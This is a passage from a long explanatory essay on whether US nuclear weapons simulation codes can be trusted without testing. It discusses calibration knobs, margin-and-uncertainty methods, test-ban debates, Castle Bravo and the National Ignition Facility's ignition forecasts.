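Code developers sounded less confident a few years later. They told the reviewers who reported to the National Academies in 2013 that they could not yet robustly predict several key phenomena, including energy flows and boosting, without calibrating the code to experiments for the particular problem. Both accounts could be accurate, because Hurricane's team may have solved one anomaly while other questions about energy flows remained, and the codes may have improved between 2013 and Goodwin's paper in 2021. Either way, the award shows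 that scientists can replace a particular fitted correction with physics, but it is much weaker evidence that the codes as a whole had become predictive.

### Counting the knobs

For some years the National Nuclear Security Administration tried to quantify this progress. Its fiscal 2011 budget request includes a measure called "Reduced Reliance on Calibration", defined as the cumulative percentage reduction in the use of knobs to simulate nuclear weapons successfully.

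| Fiscal year | Reduction in the use of knobs |
|---|---|
| 2006 | 2% (result) |
| 2007 | 8% (result) |
| 2008 | 16% (result) |
| 2009 | 25% (result) |
| 2010 | 30% (target) |
| 2011 | 35% (target) |
| 2012 | 40% (target) |
| 2013 | 45% (target) |
| 2014 | 50% (target) |
| 2015 | 55% (target) |

The final goal was for physical models to replace "several major calibration knobs" by 2024. It is hard to know what the reported percentages mean. The results for 2007, 2008 and 2009 match the targets to the percentage point, which would be unlikely if the agency were measuring something as unpredictable as scientific discovery. The match is easier to explain if managers were ticking off planned tasks that each counted for an agreed share.

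The measure's starting point is also unclear. In the same budget request, the agency planned to catalogue the most important adjustable parameters in 2011, two years after it reported cutting the use of such parameters by a quarter. At five percentage points a year, the measure would have risen from 55 percent in 2015 to 100 percent in 2024, when the agency expected to have replaced only several major adjustable parameters. The percentage therefore probably describes progress through a chosen list, not the share of all fitted numbers that the codes no longer need.

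The agency also tracked the adoption of modern codes, which accounted for 50 percent of simulation runs in 2006 and 80 percent in 2009. Over the same period, the share of investigations into warhead defects that the laboratories resolved with modern codes rose from 10 to 50 percent. These figures show that designers trusted the new codes enough to use them, but a modern code can contain knobs too. According to the 2004 plan, a basic three-dimensional weapons calculation on the computers then being planned would still rely heavily on calibration to the Nevada tests.

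Replacing a fitted model does not always improve a code straight away, either. Laboratory staff told the 2013 reviewers that switching to a more modern model of how a material responds to pressure had made their results less accurate. One would expect this if errors elsewhere in the code had cancelled an error in the old model. The staff went back to the new model in light of fresh data and expected to improve the code, and the reviewers praised this work. The knob measure counted replacements without recording whether they improved predictions, so it could not have captured an episode like this.

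The laboratories may have met their 2024 goal of replacing several major calibration knobs, but they still needed the test archive. In 2023, the National Academies still described the design tools as heavily calibrated. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) says that scientists still use data from the 928 Nevada tests to "validate and improve" their computational models.

### Margin and uncertainty

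A somewhat inaccurate code may still be good enough if the weapon has a large performance margin. Goodwin compares this with the way engineers design a suspension bridge, which they cannot test by loading it until it collapses. They estimate the worst combination of stresses the bridge will face and make it considerably stronger than that. When 300,000 people crowded onto the Golden Gate Bridge for its fiftieth anniversary, the deck sagged seven feet in the middle, but the bridge held under a load nobody had planned for.

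The laboratories apply this idea through a method called quantification of margins and uncertainties. *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (National Research Council, 2012) defines the margin as the difference between the best estimate of some aspect of a weapon's performance and the threshold it must meet. The uncertainty is the amount by which both numbers might be wrong. Confidence is high when the ratio of margin to uncertainty is well above one, and lower when it is near or below one.

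Suppose that designers expect the first stage of a weapon to produce 110 units of energy and that the second stage needs at least 100. The margin is 10. If the estimate of 110 could be off by 2.5 and the minimum of 100 by 1.5, the total uncertainty is 4 and the ratio of margin to uncertainty is 10 ÷ 4 = 2.5. Now suppose that inspectors find an unexpected kind of ageing and the designers double the uncertainty to 8. The ratio falls to 1.25, even though the weapon may work as well as before.

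The designers can restore the ratio by learning more or by changing the weapon. Doubling the margin to 20 would bring the ratio back to 2.5, but only if the change added no uncertainty. The National Research Council also warns that a change could add uncertainty, and a modified weapon is one step further from the tested design.

Old tests and new experiments reduce different parts of the uncertainty. Better data on plutonium help designers calculate what the first stage will do. If such data halved the first error in the example, from 2.5 to 1.25, the total would fall to 2.75 and the ratio would rise to 3.6. The uncertainty in the threshold is harder to reduce, because no laboratory experiment includes a real first stage setting off a real second stage. Designers know from nuclear tests how performance falls when the first stage is weak. Goodwin says that more than a thousand tests provide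 the data for that curve, including the point where it bends towards failure. So even the method that the laboratories use to express confidence without testing depends partly on data from old tests.

The ratio also depends on how designers combine the errors. Adding 2.5 and 1.5 gives 4, but if the errors are independent, a statistician would normally take the square root of the sum of their squares, about 2.9. The ratio would then rise to 3.4 without any new knowledge. According to the 2004 plan, the laboratories still had to agree on what the terms meant.

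Laboratory staff showed the 2013 reviewers how a simulated implosion changed when the staff varied the parameters within a model, swapped one model for another, or altered numerical choices such as the size of the cells. Varying the parameters had the least effect, yet early methods for estimating uncertainty had concentrated on them. The reviewers concluded that the methods needed updating to include uncertainty from the choice of model, which is much harder to quantify.

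The calibrated rule *y* = 2.5*x* shows how misleading the omission could be. The three tests allow a parameter between 2.4 and 2.6, so at *x* = 12 the rule predicts 30, give or take 1.2. If *y* must stay below 33, the margin is 3, which looks comfortable at 2.5 times the uncertainty. But the true value is 38.4. The rule has the wrong form, and varying its parameter cannot reveal this.

### The 2012 assessment

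The same National Research Council committee gave the stewardship programme its strongest outside endorsement when it found in 2012 that the technical capabilities for maintaining the stockpile without tests were better than a 2002 report had anticipated. The 2002 report, by an earlier committee, had concluded that the United States could maintain its existing weapons under a test ban if it spent enough money on them, and had advised great caution about any change to their nuclear parts.

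It cited studies finding that plutonium cores should last at least 85 to 100 years. Its other reasons were that the laboratories had much faster computers and new experimental facilities, had solved problems found in inspections, and had shown that they could make and certify new cores. However, after factories stopped making one material for the W76 submarine warhead in the 1990s, the laboratories needed substantial effort to certify its production again, which they finished in 2008.

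The committee was also more willing than its predecessor to allow changes. It thought the laboratories could consider putting nuclear components from one tested weapon into another, or altering components "within the range of U.S.-tested designs". This gave them more freedom, but past tests still limited what they could change. The committee's findings listed data from past nuclear explosions, along with computation and experiments, as part of the basis for certifying weapons. It also noted that the ratio of margin to uncertainty was relatively high for some warheads and relatively low for others.

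All of this depended on continued money and staff. In 2013 the reviewers reported that Livermore had about 17 people working on each of its main weapons codes, down from about 25 in the mid-2000s. Neither Livermore nor Los Alamos had systematic documentation of the physics in its codes, so the developers held much of that knowledge. To replace fitted numbers with physical models, the laboratories need people who know why each number is there.

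### Machine learning

The laboratories hope to improve their simulations with neural networks, which are programs that learn patterns from examples. In May 2023 Livermore added AI hardware from SambaNova to its computing centre to find out whether neural networks could make physics simulations faster and more faithful (ExchangeMonitor, *Livermore Lab, SambaNova boost computing capacity to better study nuclear-weapon physics*, 2023). Brian Van Essen, who leads the laboratory's informatics group, said that AI could improve how well existing models match experiments.

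He was talking about fusion experiments, where Livermore can fire the laser again. If a network's prediction is wrong, the next experiment shows it, and the scientists can train the network on the new result. Unless nuclear testing resumes, scientists will have no new measurements of a complete nuclear explosion to correct a network that predicts one.

A network's accuracy therefore depends heavily on its training data. Suppose the scientists in the worked example run their calibrated rule thousands of times and train a network on the output. The network will run much faster than a large simulation, which is useful because designers need huge numbers of runs to estimate uncertainty. But it will reproduce the rule's error, predicting about 30 at *x* = 12, where the true value is 38.4, and its users may find that error harder to trace.

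Training a network directly on the old tests does not solve the problem. The ratio of *y* to *x* in the three tests was 2.4, 2.5 and 2.6. A curve in which that ratio keeps rising steadily fits all three exactly and gives 38.4 at *x* = 12. A curve in which the ratio swings between 2.4 and 2.6 can also fit all three exactly, and it gives 28.8. The network cannot determine from the tests which curve is right. More tests would narrow the choice within the tested range, so this kind of machine learning makes a large archive more valuable and increases the dependence on it.

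A network could reduce dependence on the old tests if scientists trained it on simulations built from measured physics and corrected it with laboratory experiments that go beyond the conditions of those tests. In the example, they would give it the separately measured strength of the *x*² effect. The new information would still come from the laboratory measurement, and the network would only help scientists use it. JASON complained in 2011 that the laboratories were making too few such measurements of plutonium, and faster computing alone does not supply them.

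## The case that past tests are not enough

The laboratories trust a combination of old tests and new experiments to keep the stockpile reliable, but some former weapons officials expect that trust to fade. They made their case in 2009 on the Strategic Posture Commission, which Congress had set up to review nuclear policy, with each party choosing half the members. The commission's report, *America's Strategic Posture*, records that the members could not agree on whether the United States should ratify the test ban treaty. The opponents argued that doing without tests carries technical risks that no scientific programme can remove, because "full validation of these programs is likely to require testing over time". They added that confidence in each remaining weapon matters more as the arsenal shrinks.

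Experts disagreed about the treaty. McGrath's *Battle Lines Being Drawn in the CTBT Debate*, an analysis that favours the treaty, reports that about half the commission supported ratification. Two members who had run Livermore had given Congress opposite advice in 1999. Bruce Tarter, then the director, said the laboratory was still positive about maintaining the arsenal without tests, while John Foster said the weapons would become less safe and less reliable. The whole commission agreed that simulations can reduce uncertainty but not eliminate it, and its members disagreed about whether the treaty was worth the remaining risk.

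### Older warheads

Schwitters reports in a piece for the American Physical Society that the average age of the stockpile has risen by essentially one year per year since the Cold War ended. Foster complained of the same trend in 2012, on a panel at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research centre. He said the stewardship programme had failed to inspect ageing warheads as it should, and had rebuilt them too rarely to stop the average age from climbing (Robinson, Foster and Scheber 2012, *The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty*).

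HSToday reports that the Government Accountability Office, the federal auditor, says the data used to model the stockpile need updating. The weapons programme is responding with more subcritical experiments, using a new machine called Scorpius that will take a series of X-ray images of plutonium about 1,000 feet underground.

The laboratories' plutonium studies provide the main reply to the worry about ageing. JASON reviewed them and concluded in 2007, in a passage McGrath quotes, that most types of first stage have credible minimum lifetimes of more than 100 years "as regards aging of plutonium". By that estimate, a core made in 1985 for one of those types would last until at least 2085. The estimate concerns only the plutonium.

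Other parts age too, but the laboratories can test many of them without a nuclear explosion. The Foreign Service Journal (2009) quotes a 2002 National Academy panel, which included three former laboratory directors, as expecting age-related defects mainly in non-nuclear components. The panel thought that nuclear testing was not needed to find these defects and probably not to fix them. Sandia Labs' *Evaluating nuclear weapons* describes how engineers expose everything from single parts to nearly complete systems, without the nuclear material, to temperature changes, vibration, shock and radiation. Ageing that scientists can measure is therefore a reason to inspect more warheads, but only a weak reason to conduct a nuclear test.

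### Rebuilt warheads

Past tests still apply to an old warhead if it is rebuilt to its original specification, but the trouble with the W76 submarine warhead showed that factories sometimes can no longer make the original materials. Some rebuilding also changes a weapon on purpose. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) calls a change an alteration if it leaves the weapon's operational capabilities the same, and a modification if it changes them.

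In 2010 Michael Anastasio, the director of Los Alamos, warned a congressman in a letter that the available ways of extending warheads' lives, such as changes outside the nuclear components and looser military requirements, were reaching their limits. *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (Medalia, 2012), a background report for Congress, discusses this letter alongside a joint statement that the three laboratory directors issued about two weeks after the letter was released. The directors accepted a policy that excluded testing but let them refurbish warheads, reuse nuclear components from other warheads, or replace components on the basis of previously tested designs, and they called the remaining risk acceptable. Anastasio's warning is therefore better evidence that the laboratories wanted more freedom to replace parts than that they wanted to test.

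In 2009, JASON found no evidence that the changes accumulated in US warheads through ageing and rebuilding had increased the risk to certification, and thought that similar methods could extend the warheads' lives for decades. But the United States has never exploded a warhead rebuilt since 1992, so JASON had to rely on inspections, non-nuclear experiments and the codes themselves, and this evidence would only partly reassure someone who doubts the codes.

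Thomas Scheber, a former Pentagon official on the Heritage panel, contrasted the American position with France's. By his account, France kept testing until 1996 to validate its codes for a new series of warheads, and then built them. Britain, which depended on the Nevada site, had to stop within days of its next planned test. The American series ended without the kind of preparation France's last tests were meant to provide, although the American archive is about five times as large as France's.

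### Designers who never saw a test

According to Medalia, opponents of the treaty argued in the 1999 Senate debate that the tools of stewardship might take a decade to complete, and that many designers with test experience would have retired by then. The people best able to judge whether a new code was wrong might therefore leave before it was ready for them to check.

The laboratories were losing design skills as well as memories of old tests. Every member of the Strategic Posture Commission warned that design skills atrophy without use. Foster blamed Congress for blocking new designs, including a planned replacement warhead, and so denying the laboratories practice in taking a weapon from design through production to flight tests. He also noted that 557 employees had left Los Alamos about a week before he spoke, as the laboratory prepared for a $300 million shortfall.

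A nuclear test would do little about most of these problems. Foster said that if the government followed the National Research Council's 2012 advice, the laboratories could keep good staff, replace old facilities, inspect warheads properly and rebuild them faster. His list does not include nuclear testing. His complaint is also fourteen years old, and the weapons programme now has more to build. NNSA (2024) reported delivering all the modernised warheads due that year, but said that future deliveries depended on finishing new facilities.

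Los Alamos and Livermore also check each other's work, which Livermore's director described to Physics Today in 2015 as critical to the programme's success. Two laboratories are less likely than one to overlook a mistake. But as designers retire, fewer people at either laboratory have experience of nuclear tests. Their successors can use experiments to find errors in how a code models an implosion or a laser target, but not in how it models a complete weapon.

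### Faults that no test showed

The opponents' best argument concerns problems nobody knows to look for. In 1999 they said experiments and computer models might fail to reveal some faults that develop over time. Paul Robinson, a former director of Sandia who had negotiated with the Soviet Union over nuclear testing, compared warheads to patients on the Heritage panel. "You don't always get the symptoms to show themselves," he said.

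The worked example with *x* and *y* shows why better physics might not help. Suppose the scientists have learned the true law, *y* = 2*x* + 0.1*x*², and measured both effects perfectly. Suppose also that ageing adds a third effect, which starts when *x* reaches 8 and lowers *y* by 3 for every further unit of *x*. At *x* = 12 the scientists predict 38.4, but the real value is 26.4, so their prediction is 45 percent too high. Their tests at 4, 5 and 6 could not have revealed the new effect, and their laboratory measurements would reveal it only if someone happened to measure the right thing beyond 8.

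A calibrated code and a code built from measured physics both fail here because they leave out an effect that nobody has seen. A nuclear test of an old warhead could reveal that effect even if nobody had thought of it beforehand. The commission's opponents could reasonably mean this by "full validation", although they did not say how many tests it would take or how often.

The number of warheads with a fault matters because each test examines only one warhead. If every warhead of a type has a fault serious enough to spoil the explosion, a single test would find it. If one in ten has it, a single test has a 10 percent chance of finding it, and it takes 22 tests to raise that chance to 90 percent. Even in the 1980s, the United States could not have run that many tests to check each type of warhead for rare defects. Testing is therefore much better at finding faults that a whole type shares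 than faults that affect a few warheads. A test could also miss a fault that reduces a large margin without using it up.

Supporters of the treaty reply that the country could withdraw. President Clinton attached a condition that the president would be prepared to do so if the secretaries of defence and energy reported that they could no longer certify an essential type of warhead. This protects against a known problem that the laboratories cannot fix, but not against Robinson's case of a fault without symptoms, because nobody would have a reason to withhold certification.

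### The yearly assessments

The government responds to these worries by asking the laboratory directors for an assessment every year. NNSA says it examines weapons that the military returns from service to look for defects and signs of ageing, and uses the results in an annual report to the president. According to Medalia, the departments of defence and energy had completed 15 such assessments by August 2011.

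The Trump administration says the judgement still holds. Energy Secretary Chris Wright told a Senate committee in May 2026 that the directors of the weapons laboratories and the head of Strategic Command had again certified the stockpile as reliable, according to *US still has no technical need for explosive nuclear testing*, a report by the Russian state news agency TASS. Russia has an interest in publicising American statements that tests are unnecessary, but Wright was speaking for an administration that had ordered new testing, so he had little reason to overstate the case against it. He was, however, relaying the directors' view, and their reasoning is secret.

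The certificate's value depends on the inspections behind it. In 2010 George Miller, then director of Livermore, wrote that the programme for inspecting warheads was "becoming inadequate", which was also Foster's complaint. Later that year the administration promised about 4 billion dollars more over five years, and the three directors said they were very pleased. They had a reason to stress the risks while Congress was deciding their budgets, but they would also have found it awkward in any year to admit that the programme they ran could no longer do its job.

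The assessments also don't cover the long-term decline that worries the opponents, since a director can honestly certify the stockpile this year and still expect confidence in it to fall over time. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos, told the Senate in 2008 that without nuclear tests confidence would slowly fall to zero. Although he accepted almost all of the technical case for testing, he favoured ratifying the treaty because American tests might lead other countries to test again. His deciding concern was how much those countries would gain.

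### Other countries' tests

Many calls for American tests rest on a different argument, that other countries are testing and the United States should too. On that argument, a test might be worth having even if the codes were perfect, but the reason for it would disappear if everyone else verifiably stopped. In March 2026 Thomas DiNanno, a senior State Department official, told senators that Chinese and Russian tests put the United States at an "intolerable disadvantage", according to The Straits Times' *Top US official does not rule out resuming underground nuclear weapons tests*. Moscow and Beijing deny the tests. Administration officials have given different reasons for testing. Wright told the Senate that there was no technical need but that the president might have "other reasons" to test. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had defended President Trump's order to resume testing partly as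 a way to make sure that the weapons work (quoted in Losey, 2025, *Experts*).

Robinson's position combines the two arguments. He recalled that in 1995 the laboratories asked for permission to continue explosions of less than a kiloton, mainly to check that the first stage of a weapon still worked. The government chose a complete ban instead. He thinks other states can carry out such experiments undetected and so obtain direct proof that their weapons work, while the United States must rely on inspecting its own.

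Part of this claim is about what small tests can teach, and it would hold even if no other country were testing. If such a test can show that an old first stage still works, the United States has given up useful evidence by not testing. The other part is that rivals are collecting that evidence. Their tests do not make any American warhead less reliable, but they could matter if they changed what rivals believed about American weapons. Brandon Williams, who heads the National Nuclear Security Administration, told the Senate that adversaries have no doubts about those weapons, citing more than a thousand non-explosive tests a year. His guarantee is not evidence of what Russian or Chinese officials think.

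The outside scientists give Robinson some support. McGrath cites the 2002 panel's view that secret tests by experienced nuclear states would add little to the threat they already pose, but the panel was discussing new weapons, while Robinson was talking about confidence in old ones. On old weapons, Robinson could quote the 2012 committee, which thought it plausible that repeated experiments with a tiny nuclear release could help Russia maintain its arsenal, although it judged that the United States could do without them.

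## How codes have fared beyond tested conditions

Much of the dispute over testing is about whether a code can predict how a weapon will behave in conditions that no test has covered. The government keeps the most direct evidence secret. The public evidence comes from nuclear tests that went wrong, laser fusion experiments, and outside reviews of the codes.

### Tests that surprised their designers

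The best-known surprise is Castle Bravo, which the United States exploded at Bikini Atoll on 1 March 1954. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* gives the predicted yield as 6 to 7 megatons (a megaton is the energy of a million tons of TNT), and Brookings' *Castle Bravo* gives it as 5 to 6. The device released 15 megatons, two to three times the prediction, and remains the largest American test.

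Bravo used a new kind of fusion fuel, which contained two isotopes of lithium (forms of the element that differ in weight). According to the Nuclear Secrecy Blog, the designers wrongly assumed that only one of them would react. Their model therefore left out a source of energy, and adjusting the numbers already in it could not have corrected the error. Because the fuel was new, a code fitted perfectly to every earlier American test could have made the same mistake, and a faster computer would not have helped. A laboratory measurement of how the neglected isotope reacts might have prevented the mistake, and the laboratories now rely on such experiments.

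The fallout was a second surprise. Kunkle and Ristvet (2013), in *Castle Bravo*, explain that the planners drew on a 10.4-megaton test of 1952, after which monitors could account for only about 5 percent of the radioactive debris. The rest seemed to have stayed in the stratosphere, where it would lose most of its radioactivity before it came down. For Bravo the planners therefore treated the source of the fallout as a column 15 miles wide that ended at the base of the stratosphere. They were unsure of this, so for safety they counted fallout for 12 hours instead of 6, widened the edges of the danger area, and included smaller particles, which doubled the size of the area.

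Their plot showed the inhabited islands as safe. But the head of the cloud spread to about 100 miles across, and large particles fell out of it quickly. Within five hours, potentially lethal fallout was reaching the uninhabited northern islands of Rongelap Atoll, 110 miles away. Fallout also irradiated islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

The unexpectedly high yield does not explain the error. Navy scientists had predicted Bravo's fallout by scaling up the fallout from a 1.1-kiloton surface explosion in Nevada. After the test, they recalculated it with the actual yield, using a rule in which distances grow with the cube root of the yield. Bravo's 15,000 kilotons was about 13,600 times the Nevada yield, so distances grew by a factor of about 24. The inhabited atolls still lay far outside the predicted hazardous area. Under this rule, a yield 2.5 times the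 forecast carries the fallout only about 36 percent further.

Three groups later reconstructed where the fallout had gone. One put 80 percent of the radioactivity in the stem of the mushroom cloud, while another put about 90 percent in its head. All three reconstructions agreed reasonably well with the radiation measured on the islands, although one gave a narrow band of fallout and another a very wide one. A survey of the open ocean after a 13.5-megaton test later in the same series supported the wide pattern. The narrow pattern came from a model that an Air Force officer had developed from small explosions in Nevada. The model worked for devices on towers, but not for a huge surface explosion.

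Kunkle and Ristvet wrote partly to answer accusations that the task force had knowingly endangered the islanders, so they had a reason to present the failed fallout forecast as careful. Fallout models are far simpler than weapons codes, but weapons codes could fail in a similar way. Safety factors do not help much when a model misrepresents the underlying process, and models that contradict each other can match the same data.

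Other tests fell short of their forecasts. In May 1958 Livermore exploded a device called Sycamore, which it expected to yield 5 megatons. The device yielded 92 kilotons, less than 2 percent of the forecast, according to a list in *Before After Above Ground Testing Was Banned LLNL* (2025) by Tri-Valley CAREs, a group that campaigns against Livermore's weapons work. Tests still surprised designers after decades of experience. In September 1980 a Nevada test called Riola exploded with "only a small fraction of the expected yield", according to *The Containment of Underground Nuclear Explosions*. Instruments beyond the site detected radioactivity from Riola, although the panel that judged whether each explosion would stay sealed underground had given its location eight A ratings.

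*Tickling the Sleeping Dragon's Tail* (Frankel, Scouras and Ullrich, 2021), written for the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, reviews the history of such surprises. It covers surprises in weapon development and safety, in the vulnerability of military equipment, and in the conditions an explosion creates around it. Many of these have little to do with weapons codes. Unexpected damage to a missile's re-entry vehicle, for example, comes from a mistake about the vehicle that the radiation hits, not about the bomb.

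Nobody can calculate a failure rate from these cases using public sources. The Energy Department's list of tests gives yields, often only as ranges, but not the forecasts. Surprises are more likely than successes to be recorded in histories, and designers often fired a device because they were unsure how it would behave. The codes of 1954, 1958 and 1980 were also much cruder than today's. Still, the cases show that experienced designers can be badly wrong about an untested device and find out only when they test it.

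Scientists at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory disagreed about how relevant past warhead problems were to keeping the stockpile reliable. The laboratory's 1987 *Report to Congress on stockpile reliability, weapon remanufacture* included a history of problems in deployed warheads whose resolution had involved nuclear tests. *Maintaining the US stockpile of nuclear weapons during a test ban*, a conference paper from the same laboratory, concluded that this experience had "little if any relevance" to keeping the 1987 stockpile reliable. It recommended a programme to prepare for maintaining warheads without tests, five years before the United States stopped testing.

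### The National Ignition Facility

Laser fusion gives a better public test of the codes, because scientists can check forecasts by experiment and publish much of what they find. At Livermore's National Ignition Facility, 192 laser beams heat the inside of a small hollow cylinder, filling it with x-rays. The x-rays compress a capsule of hydrogen fuel about a millimetre in size until nuclei in it fuse. If the products of fusion heat the fuel enough, the reaction spreads. Livermore claims ignition when the fusion energy exceeds the laser energy that drove the shot.

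The codes are closely related to the weapons codes. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Ignition Codes* (2025) describes two of them: Lasnex, begun in 1970, and HYDRA, begun in 1994. Both simulate an implosion, the flow of x-rays and the burning of fusion fuel. Outside reviewers reported to the National Academies in 2013 that the integrated codes built for weapons design had also proved valuable for designing fusion capsules.

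Livermore had compared its Lasnex code with laser experiments since the 1970s. Its designers had that experience when they chose a target meant to ignite in the National Ignition Campaign of 2009 to 2012. The target did not ignite, and no shot at the National Ignition Facility achieved ignition until December 2022.

One cause was the "tent", a very thin membrane that holds the capsule in place. Some scientists had feared for years that it would spoil the implosion. In 2007 the codes could not simulate it, largely because the computers were too slow to represent something so fine. Mordy Rosen, who joined the fusion programme in 1976, recalls that the tent "cut the original target design to pieces". By 2014 the facility was producing data and HYDRA could simulate the tent properly. The simulations showed that it scarred the capsule during the implosion. Designers reoriented the tent to grip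 the capsule at the poles, and the next experiments showed the improvement the code had predicted.

The tent was only one of many such details. Although the scientists had suspected the problem in advance, they needed more computing power and new measurements to find out how serious it was. The 2013 reviewers wrote that designers should check that their equations are accurate in the range they are about to enter, and do smaller experiments first if the equations are not. They said this step "might have been incomplete" in the ignition experiments.

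The codes also clearly succeeded in predicting one effect outside tested conditions. When a capsule ignites, it bursts into the surrounding gas of charged particles and reheats the cylinder from inside. This happens only after ignition, so nobody could have fitted a code to it before the first ignition shot. Rosen says that Lasnex and HYDRA predicted the effect "correctly and in detail". He is judging his own programme, but the laboratory has published x-ray measurements from several shots that show the reheating.

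### The forecast of December 2022

On 5 December 2022 the facility delivered 2.05 megajoules of laser energy to a capsule and produced 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy, a gain of 1.5. The best earlier shots had reached a gain of about 0.7. HYDRA had predicted a yield more than 2.5 times that of the previous shot, and the result fell within the range the laboratory says it forecast.

Spears, Brandon and colleagues (2025) report in Science that their model, in a separate forecast made before the shot, gave ignition a probability of more than 70 percent (*Predicting fusion ignition at the National Ignition Facility with physics-informed deep learning*). Gizmodo's *Scientists Taught AI to Predict Nuclear Fusion Success* gives the figure as 74 percent. Kim Budil, Livermore's director, told reporters about a week after the shot that the chance of a gain above 1 had been better than 50 percent,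 according to FedScoop's *Machine-learning models predicted ignition in fusion breakthrough experiment*. These figures are consistent, although Budil's was much less precise.

*Data-driven Prediction of Scaling and Ignition of Inertial Confinement Fusion Experiments*, a conference abstract, describes the method as a statistical model that learns from simulations and data from earlier shots. The model also takes in expert judgement, design changes and the variation from one shot to the next. In a simplified version, scientists would run a code 1,000 times with different values for things they do not know exactly, such as flaws in the capsule. They would compare the runs with earlier shots and find that perhaps 100 sets of values reproduce those shots well. They would then simulate the new design with only those 100. If 74 of these simulations ignited, the forecast would be a 74 percent chance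 of ignition. The neural network stands in for the slow code.

The team fitted its model to earlier shots at the same facility, the best of which had returned 70 percent of the laser energy, and then predicted a shot with about twice the gain. This was a real extrapolation, because output rises steeply around ignition, but a much smaller one than in 2009, when the codes had no data from the facility.

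One success is also weak evidence that a forecast probability was accurate. Ignition was only about 1.5 times as likely under a forecast of 74 percent as under one of 50 percent. It was 7.4 times as likely as under a forecast of 10 percent, so the shot does count heavily against the view that ignition was very unlikely. The public learned of the forecast only after the shot had worked. *Machine Learning Enabled Quantitative Prediction of the First-Ever Igniting Inertial Confinement Fusion* (2023) remarks that the outcome "did not come as a big surprise", which would be more persuasive if the team had published its number on 4 December.

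Later shots show a different limit on prediction. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026) reports that on 7 April 2025 the facility produced 8.6 megajoules from 2.08 megajoules of laser energy, a record gain of 4.13. The shot retested a design that had earlier produced about 5 megajoules, so the same design gave about 70 percent more energy the second time. The laboratory attributes the improvement to a better-made target and better delivery of the laser energy. No code could have forecast the difference without data on how well the capsule was made and how well the lasers would perform.

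### How fusion capsules differ from weapons

It would be a mistake to read the facility's record straight across to warheads.

| | Fusion capsule at Livermore | Nuclear weapon |
|---|---|---|
| What drives it | Lasers, measured on every shot | Chemical explosive, then fission |
| Materials | Hydrogen fuel in a small capsule, with no plutonium | Plutonium and other materials, plus fusion fuel |
| Energy released | At most 8.6 megajoules so far, equal to about 2 kg of TNT | Thousands to millions of tons of TNT |
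| New full experiments | A fraction of several hundred shots a year | None in the United States since 1992 |
| Record of complete explosions | None before 2009 | More than a thousand American tests |

Some of these differences make the capsule the harder problem. Designers had to reach ignition for the first time with a fixed amount of laser energy, and small flaws in the capsule could prevent it. Warheads had already worked in tests, and some have a wide margin. A code that wrongly forecast the laser results would therefore not necessarily misjudge an old warhead.

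Other differences make a weapon harder to simulate than the capsule. The capsule has no fission chain reaction, no plutonium and no first stage whose boosted yield must set off a second. Even a one-kiloton explosion releases roughly half a million times as much energy as the record laser shot. Success with a capsule is good evidence for the parts of a code that model x-rays and fusion burn, but little evidence for the parts that model plutonium.

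The most important difference is the chance to learn from mistakes. Livermore's first target failed, and the laboratory then had ten years of shots to find out why. Marty Marinak, who leads the HYDRA project, attributes the code's quality to 30 years of comparison with experiments. The laboratories could compare their weapons codes with nuclear tests only until 1992.

### Errors that cancel

The 2013 reviewers described the codes' treatment of energy flows and boosting as "problem-dependent calibration from experiments". A calibrated number is problem-dependent if developers have to choose a different value for each kind of problem, whereas a physical constant such as the speed of light has the same value in every calculation. A problem-dependent number compensates for something the code gets wrong, and developers cannot know what value a new problem needs.

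Errors that cancel could also explain why the newer pressure model made results less accurate. The reviewers did not report the cause, and the new model might have been wrong. An example with made-up numbers shows how a correct model can make a code's results worse.

Suppose a process produces energy and loses some of it. In one tested design, the true gain is 100 and the true loss is 40, which leaves 60. A code puts the gain at 110 and the loss at 50. Both figures are wrong, but the code also gives 60, so it appears to match the test perfectly. In another design with the same gain but a different loss, the two errors may no longer cancel.

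| Design | True result | Code's result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested design | 100 − 40 = 60 | 110 − 50 = 60 | none |
| Loss 5% larger | 100 − 42 = 58 | 110 − 52.5 = 57.5 | 1% too low |
| Loss halved | 100 − 20 = 80 | 110 − 25 = 85 | 6% too high |
| Loss doubled | 100 − 80 = 20 | 110 − 100 = 10 | 50% too low |

Tests of similar designs would never reveal the problem, because a 1 percent error is smaller than the measurement uncertainty. Then a physicist measures the gain in the laboratory as 100 and corrects the code. For the tested design, the code now gives 100 − 50 = 50, which is 17 percent too low. The correct gain has made the prediction worse, so a manager who cares about this year's results has good reason to restore the old number.

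Scientists can separate the gain from the loss in two ways. They can measure the loss separately, which is the laboratories' present strategy, or they can use tests of designs that differ widely. If two designs have the same gain but the second loses twice as much as the first, and their results are 60 and 20, then the first design's loss must be 40 and the gain 100. Scientists could not work this out from any number of similar tests, so the variety of a test archive matters as well as its size. The method only works if they have the right equation.

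The size of a code's cells can cause a related problem, and it also affected the simulated implosion that staff showed to the reviewers. If developers fitted a parameter using coarse cells, part of its value may correct for the coarseness, so the fit can get worse when a better computer allows finer cells.

The reviewers called the modelling work for the core weapons mission "quite impressive". They put one concern, about how the codes treat the flow and mixing of materials, in a classified annex, so outsiders cannot judge how serious it is.

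### Changes certified without a test

Since 1992 the laboratories have had to rely on their codes for real decisions, including certifying new plutonium cores and rebuilt warheads. The certificates show that qualified people were willing to sign, but such confidence can be mistaken. Bravo's designers were confident enough in their estimate of about 6 megatons to let thousands of people gather within range, and they learned it was wrong only when the bomb exploded. The country has not exploded any of the certified warheads, so their record looks the same from outside whether the codes are excellent or slightly wrong.

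The better reason to trust the certificates is that the laboratories have applied the codes to weapons close to tested designs. A new core for an existing warhead is supposed to copy one that worked, so the laboratories need to judge only whether a difference in manufacture matters. The policy the laboratory directors accepted in 2010 likewise limited replacement components to previously tested designs, for which Mortensen and colleagues thought past tests could support certification.

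New designs would require the codes to extrapolate further from past tests. Frankel and colleagues support developing low-yield weapons and think that simple designs, or old ones that were tested but never put into service, could probably do without a nuclear test. They expect that even specialised new designs would not need one for years. This is a judgement about which weapons are similar enough to those already tested, and they trust the codes most for the weapons that are most similar.

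They are more worried about the people who certify the weapons. They think the present system has an inherent conflict of interest, and they want a standing independent body to review the stockpile. They also want the government to admit that stewardship could fail and to plan for using weapons whose reliability is uncertain. They still advise against resuming tests, mainly because other states would follow.

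### What would settle the question

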